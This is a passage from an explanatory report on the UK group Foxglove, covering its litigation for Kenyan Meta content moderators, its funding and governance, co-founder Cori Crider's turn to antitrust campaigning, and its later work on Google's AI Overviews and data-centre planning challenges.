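By then the Nairobi centre was closing. In January 2023 its roughly 260 moderators learned that they were losing their jobs. Meta was moving the work from Sama to Majorel, an outsourcing company based in Luxembourg. In March, 183 moderators sued over the dismissals. They alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, which would have shut out the people most likely to organise.

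On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya went further than Gakeri. He held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did their work on Facebook's own software. He blocked the redundancies and ordered Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. Foxglove calls the employer finding the first of its kind in the world. The finding directly addressed Crider's complaint about outsourcing, but it was part of an interim order, which protects the parties until trial and does not finally decide the case.

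It was also hard to get results from the order. In August Meta agreed to mediation, which failed. Nothias quotes Mutemi accusing the companies of "buying time". The moderators then asked the court to find Meta in contempt. In December Justice Nduma Nderi declined, but gave them 45 days to amend their application. Dark told Reuters that Foxglove had "prevailed on every substantive point so far", according to Malalo and Holland (2023), in *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*.

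In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases as "devoid of merit", MyJoyOnline reported, and allowed the cases to go to trial. Meta had previously answered complaints about conditions in Kenya by saying that it required its partners to provide industry-leading conditions. The ruling, which Kenya's lower courts must follow, is the most solid legal result of Foxglove's work with moderators. British ministers had avoided a precedent by conceding before a hearing.

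The ruling settled where the moderators could sue, but not whether they should win. Justice Nderi was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), Kiana Monique Arendse, a claimant, said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) then carried an allAfrica summary, dated 27 April, reporting that the labour court had ruled for 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama.

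It is not clear how much that ruling decided. Foxglove's record of its work, which includes events from June 2026, does not list the ruling as a success and describes Motaung's case as continuing. In November the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Thirty former moderators have also sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

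### Whether companies can move the work

The Nairobi redundancies showed a weakness in Crider's argument. Meta still needed moderators, but it could change contractors, and the people who had sued or organised lost their jobs. Something similar may have happened in Barcelona, where the Telus subsidiary laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. More than half of them had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A small union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the redundancies, arguing that they were retaliation, although the main unions had agreed to the terms. The timing does not prove retaliation, since a company can end a contract for commercial reasons.

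Moving the work does not necessarily let a company escape claims about its past conduct. In a separate Kenyan case that Foxglove also supports, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred during Ethiopia's civil war. The High Court accepted jurisdiction in 2025 because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Sama stopped the work three months after the filing. On that reasoning, a company that left before anyone sued might be harder to sue in Kenya. Gakeri's reasoning in Motaung's case is harder to avoid, because Meta would have to give up its Kenyan users and advertisers as well as its moderators.

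Governments may also hesitate to enforce higher standards for fear of losing the work. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. A country that raises standards alone risks losing those jobs to one that does not, so moderators have good reason to organise across borders. Foxglove co-hosted a summit in Nairobi for more than 150 people who had worked on TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT, and they resolved to form Africa's first union for content moderators. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, the union dates from May 2023 and had the support of the Communications Workers' Union, an established Kenyan union. The new union gave moderators from rival platforms a common organisation, but it could not stop Meta from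 changing contractors.

A company can also replace moderators with software. Crider complained in 2020 that employers were "turning a worker into a robot, before the robot takes their job". Meta is now moving towards using more AI in moderation, but a former trainer says in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) that human reviewers remain essential. If Meta needs fewer reviewers, those who stay may find it harder to bargain, even if their work is still necessary.

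Warehouse work is harder to move, because a company that promises fast delivery needs its warehouses near its customers. Foxglove has supported Amazon workers in Coventry, in the English Midlands, who objected to constant surveillance and to targets that counted their "time off task". Foxglove and the GMB union backed strikes and then a 2024 vote on whether Amazon should have to recognise the union, which the workers lost by 27 votes. More than 900 of them joined a legal challenge to Amazon's tactics, which included a QR code that let staff leave the union with one click. Foxglove and its supporters also lobbied the new Labour government, and Foxglove says that changes in the Employment Rights Bill should prevent many of those tactics in future votes.

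## How Foxglove was funded and staffed, and what happened after Crider left

### Neither a charity nor a law firm

Foxglove is a community interest company (CIC). It is neither a law firm nor a charity, though journalists have called it both. Foxglove's *Director of Legal*, a job advertisement from May 2026, describes the group as "a CIC, not a practising law firm". It has backed cases for visa applicants, students and content moderators without acting as their law firm.

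Foxglove's own lawyers look for people harmed by a technology, collect evidence, work out the legal argument and help draft the papers. An outside firm then represents the client, as Mercy Mutemi's firm did for Daniel Motaung in Kenya. This lets a handful of people run cases in several countries without a licence to practise in each. But the outside firm owes its duty to the client, so Foxglove cannot stop the client from accepting a private settlement.

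In most of its early cases, Foxglove supported other claimants, such as the patients' group Just Treatment, the Doctors' Association UK and the National Pensioners Convention in the 2021 challenge over GP records. More recently, Foxglove has also gone to court in its own name, including with the environmental charity Global Action Plan over the Buckinghamshire data centre. As a claimant, it has more say over whether to settle, but it also risks having to pay the other side's costs.

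As a community interest company (CIC), Foxglove pays more tax than it would as a charity, which would normally pay none on a surplus that it kept for its work. It owed £37,626 in corporation tax for 2022–23. But being a CIC allowed its founders to sit on the board and draw a salary, which charity trustees usually cannot do. In June 2024 the only directors were Crider, Dark and Curling, none of whom was independent of the management. The company paid its directors £246,685 that year, or about £82,000 each if they shared it equally. Crider's friend Alix Dunn joined as a non-executive director in September 2024.

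Crider directed the legal work with a colleague and led communications. Foxglove says that when Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, pulled out of a debate about NHS data, she made her case to a cardboard cut-out of him. Curling, the solicitor among the three, worked on the cases. Dark handled much of the other work, including approving the accounts, running the crowdfunding appeal for the GP records case and asking foundations for money.

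### Where the money came from

Foxglove's financial year ends on 30 June. The table covers Foxglove's first two periods and the two latest years with accounts on its website. It has also filed accounts for 2024–25 at Companies House.

| Period | Income | Spending | Reserves at the end | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to June 2020 | £152,751 | £142,431 | £8,600 | 2 |
| 2020–21 | £466,017 | £373,254 | £84,547 | 4 |
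| 2022–23 | £1,212,319 | £1,029,558 | £287,168 | 9 |
| 2023–24 | £1,286,684 | £1,265,066 | £304,628 | 7 |

No auditor has checked these figures, because the company is small enough to be exempt. Its accountants prepared the accounts from the company's records and gave no opinion on them.

Foxglove spent £72,433 on communications and only £7,052 on legal expenses in 2020–21, the year of the exam challenge, according to its *Report and Accounts*. It did more legal work than the second figure suggests, since much of the £206,427 salary bill presumably paid for its own lawyers' time. Still, a pre-action letter costs little if the government gives in within days. By 2022–23 Foxglove was supporting cases against Meta, which did not give in, and it spent more on legal expenses (£133,708) than on communications (£36,750).

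Foxglove's spending rose by about £235,000 the following year, mostly because it passed more money to partner organisations. These payments rose from £2,995 to £220,850, according to its *Report and Accounts* for 2023–24, which does not list the recipients. Foxglove had begun to act partly as a funder, while its own operations hardly grew and its average staff fell from nine to seven.

Most of Foxglove's money came from foundations. In 2020–21, grants made up 82% of income and public donations 18%. By 2023–24, the shares were 88% and just under 5%, with most of the rest coming from a contract and bank interest. Donations fell from £84,846 to £58,273 over the same period, while total income nearly tripled.

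This makes Foxglove's *Funding* page misleading in its emphasis. It reads, "We rely on donations from hundreds of individuals," and adds that donations pay for investigations, legal actions and campaigning. In 2023–24, those donations would have covered less than three weeks of spending. Although the page names five of the foundations and links to accounts that list the rest, a reader who went no further would get the wrong idea of who provided most of the money.

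Small donors have mattered more to particular cases. In 2021 the appeal for the GP records challenge raised £61,199 from 2,882 pledges, an average of about £21, according to Dark's *Stop the plans to centralise NHS health data without consent*. An appeal like this shows ministers that people care about an issue, but it works best for a cause the public already understands. Raising money this way for months of research into a little-known system would be much harder.

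### What grants made possible, and the risks

A commercial law firm would have struggled to earn enough from Foxglove's cases against government. Judicial reviews rarely produce damages that a lawyer could take a share of, and a student or an immigration charity can't easily pay for months of preparation. Grants let Foxglove do the work without depending on the client's money.

The terms of Foxglove's grants mattered as well as their size, because a restricted grant pays for a named project, while an unrestricted one can be spent on any of the recipient's work. In 2020–21 Foxglove received £171,426 in unrestricted grants. This equals the sum of the £92,765 it got from Luminate, a foundation set up by eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, and the £78,661 it got from George Soros's Open Society Foundations, so these two donors almost certainly supplied all of its unrestricted grant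 money. Foxglove took on the exam algorithm that year at a few days' notice, so no funder could have planned a project for the case in advance.

Relying on two donors was risky. One of them, Luminate, soon announced that it would wind down its domestic work in Europe by the end of 2023. In her account for Luminate, Dark asked other funders for core funding and for money to support tech workers.

Luminate still contributed £53,265 in 2023–24, and other foundations more than made up for the reduction. The Ford Foundation gave £201,220, the Sigrid Rausing Trust £150,000 and the Oak Foundation £100,000. Open Society's branches together provided more than any of these, £269,001, through two grants and a contract with its legal arm, the Open Society Justice Initiative. That was about a fifth of Foxglove's income. Open Society and the other three donors, excluding Luminate, supplied 56%.

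By that year more than half of Foxglove's income was unrestricted, compared with 37% in 2020–21. Donors had also paid it £1.65 million in advance for later periods, more than a year's spending. Its reserves would have lasted about three months, the target it set in 2021. Losing one large donor would therefore have hurt, but Foxglove would have had time to adjust.

Restricted grants raise a different problem, because they influence which work grows even if the donor never interferes in a case. If a donor pays for work with tech workers but not for work on benefit algorithms, Foxglove can hire more people for the first. For example, the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Tech Worker Justice Lab* lists $400,000 for 2023 and 2024 to support Foxglove's programme for workers. Crider had wanted to work with moderators since 2019, so Ford did not invent the programme, but it helped make it one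 of the best-funded parts of the organisation.

### Crider's departure and her case against monopoly

Crider resigned as a director on 31 August 2024, according to the accounts, although Companies House dates the change to 13 September. Dark and Curling stayed on as co-executive directors, and Foxglove began recruiting a director of advocacy. Crider became a senior fellow at two organisations that campaign against concentrated economic power, the Open Markets Institute in Washington and the newer Future of Technology Institute in Brussels. A year later she was still on Foxglove's advisory council.

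In 2025, Crider told Computer Says Maybe why she had made the move. She was proudest of the litigation for content moderators, above all the Kenyan finding that Meta was their true employer. But during those cases, she saw the company's allies respond outside court. Kenya's president, William Ruto, visited Silicon Valley to seek jobs for Kenya, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, went to Kenya and talked about paying people who made content for its platforms. The outsourcing industry then backed a law that, in her view, would have undone the moderators' court victories.

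Crider concluded that winning in court was not enough against a company with that much political influence. Beyond the usual complaints that a monopoly raises prices or treats its workers badly, she worried more that it could become "a power bigger than your democracy itself" and get any rule changed that a judge enforced against it. Her account of Kenya doesn't prove that Meta was behind the proposed law, since a government with very high youth unemployment has its own reasons to please an industry that offers jobs. But either explanation supports her narrower point that a court ruling can be undone by changing the law it rests on.

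Under her new approach, which she calls "break and build", governments would first separate the businesses that let one company control a market, then help alternatives grow, for example by having public bodies favour local suppliers when they buy cloud computing. Crider thinks each step would fail without the other, because a European search engine or office package would struggle to attract investment while a dominant company could copy it, buy it or shut it out, and a break-up would achieve little if nobody was ready to compete. She therefore began to spend her time with publishers, small cloud companies and officials instead of judges.

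Google's advertising business is her main example. When someone opens a news site, an automated auction decides in a fraction of a second which advertisement appears. Google supplies the software many publishers use to sell the space and the tools many advertisers use to buy it, and runs the largest exchange between them. It can take a fee at each stage and favour its own exchange. Crider blames this for much of the decline of journalism, and says that Europe has lost 30% of its media jobs since 2008. Newspapers also lost classified advertising and paying readers over those years, so the figure doesn't show how many jobs a break-up would have saved.

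After a dozen years of fighting state power, Crider was now asking states to use more of it. Dunn objected that governments were still using technology to abuse people's rights, and she did not trust them to take power away from companies. Crider replied that she wanted officials to open up markets that private companies had closed, not to choose the winners or run the economy. Her reply answers the worry about central planning better than Dunn's worry about abuse. A government that buys from a local cloud company instead of Amazon can still use the service to spy on people, and Foxglove's first cases were about governments misusing systems they already controlled.

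In 2020 Crider also had doubts about American antitrust law, which limits monopolies. For decades US courts had judged monopolies largely by their effect on prices, a poor test for services that users get free. By 2025 she was more hopeful. She pointed out that American officials had brought their cases against the large technology companies under statutes more than a century old. She argued that parliaments did not need to pass new laws if officials were willing to use the ones they had.

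In the Politico article *Breaking up with Google*, Crider urged the European Union to follow the Americans and break up Google's advertising business. On the podcast, she said Europe should not wait for the US courts, because Google would appeal for years.

The results so far give her earlier doubts some support. American judges applying the old statutes have found that Google broke the law but have declined to split it up. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, but she later declined to order the sale of its exchange, a decision that the Open Markets Institute condemned. Another judge had already refused to break up Google's search business. Crider had said she would know her approach was working when authorities went beyond a "parking ticket fine". In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95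 billion and told it to end the conflicts of interest in its advertising business. A year later, according to the Balanced Economy Project's *On the Brink-ema of the Break Up*, nothing structural had changed, and Google had earned about €105 billion in the EU since the decision.

Her historical examples also support remedies short of a break-up. In 1956 the US government made AT&T license thousands of patents to other companies for free, including those on the transistor, and Crider credits this with starting the computer age. She also argues that Google could emerge only because the government had sued Microsoft in the 1990s. But AT&T kept its telephone monopoly in 1956, and Microsoft successfully appealed an order to split it in two. If those cases made room for new companies, they did so by forcing a monopolist to share its technology or change its behaviour. Crider wants similar measures,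 such as making Google license its search index, and on this evidence they may be a more realistic goal than splitting up the company.

### Foxglove without Crider

Foxglove kept working with tech workers after Crider left. In October 2025 the Ford Foundation approved another $460,000 for this programme and a related fellowship. The grant covers 2025 and 2026, but Ford approved it more than nine months after its start date, so Foxglove may have spent much of 2025 unsure whether it would get the money. Foxglove has also supported two groups of TikTok workers in London who accuse the company of union-busting. TikTok announced mass redundancies among its moderators a week before one group was due to vote on forming a union.

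The group also took up Crider's new subject. In June 2025 Foxglove and its partners complained to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, about Google's AI Overviews. These AI-written summaries appear above ordinary search results and often draw on news reports. A reader who gets the answer from the summary has less reason to visit the newspaper's site, and the complaint cited falls in traffic of up to 79%. A publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of the summaries had to withdraw them from Google's search results too, and would have lost even more readers by doing so.

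A law that came into force in 2025 allows the CMA to write rules for a single dominant company. In June 2026 the CMA announced that it would use this power to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews. Foxglove lists this as a success, while pressing the CMA to act faster and not to leave Google to check its own compliance. Foxglove's complaint was not the only cause, because the CMA had begun investigating Google's search business five months before Foxglove wrote to it. The opt-out doesn't oblige Google to pay for the articles it uses, but it gives publishers something to bargain with, provided Google doesn't push those who opt out further down the search results. Foxglove got this far without a lawsuit by asking a regulator to use its powers, much as Crider now recommends.

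Data centres became Foxglove's other large new area of work. It opposes new "hyperscale" sites, the very large ones that serve companies such as Google and Microsoft, unless they run entirely on new renewable energy generated on site and the public does not bear the costs. In August 2026 Curling said that a single site could need a gigawatt of power, enough for millions of homes (Hegarty, 2026, *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call to “put the brakes”*). Crider's colleagues had started by asking how government software affected people, and their work now extended to who would pay for the electricity and water that such software uses.

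In the Buckinghamshire case, the government had let a 90-megawatt data centre go ahead without an environmental impact assessment, which developers must produce if a project is likely to have significant effects on its surroundings. It did so because the developer, Greystoke, had proposed measures to limit the harm, but nothing legally bound Greystoke to carry them out. Days before the hearing, the government conceded that this was "a serious logical error", and Greystoke gave up its defence a few months later.

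Foxglove then used similar arguments abroad. In September 2026 it joined the Housing Assembly, a South African campaign group, in an appeal against a data centre that the American company Equinix plans to build in Cape Town. The two groups say Equinix has left out basic information that residents need to decide whether to consent to the project, according to *Foxglove and housing campaigners appeal against Cape Town hyperscale data centre* (Hegarty, 2026). Crider had made the same complaint about government algorithms, but residents have a better chance to act on it in a planning dispute, because the planning process invites objections before construction starts.

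The Buckinghamshire concession has not stopped other authorities from skipping the assessment. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) reported that Central Bedfordshire Council had approved a large data centre at Houghton Regis without requiring one, and that in December 2026 Foxglove was preparing a legal challenge. Foxglove argues that the council did not properly assess the greenhouse gases the site would produce. If the council fights the case, a judge may have to decide how much a public body must know about a data centre's effects before it can approve one without a full assessment, a question the government avoided in Buckinghamshire.
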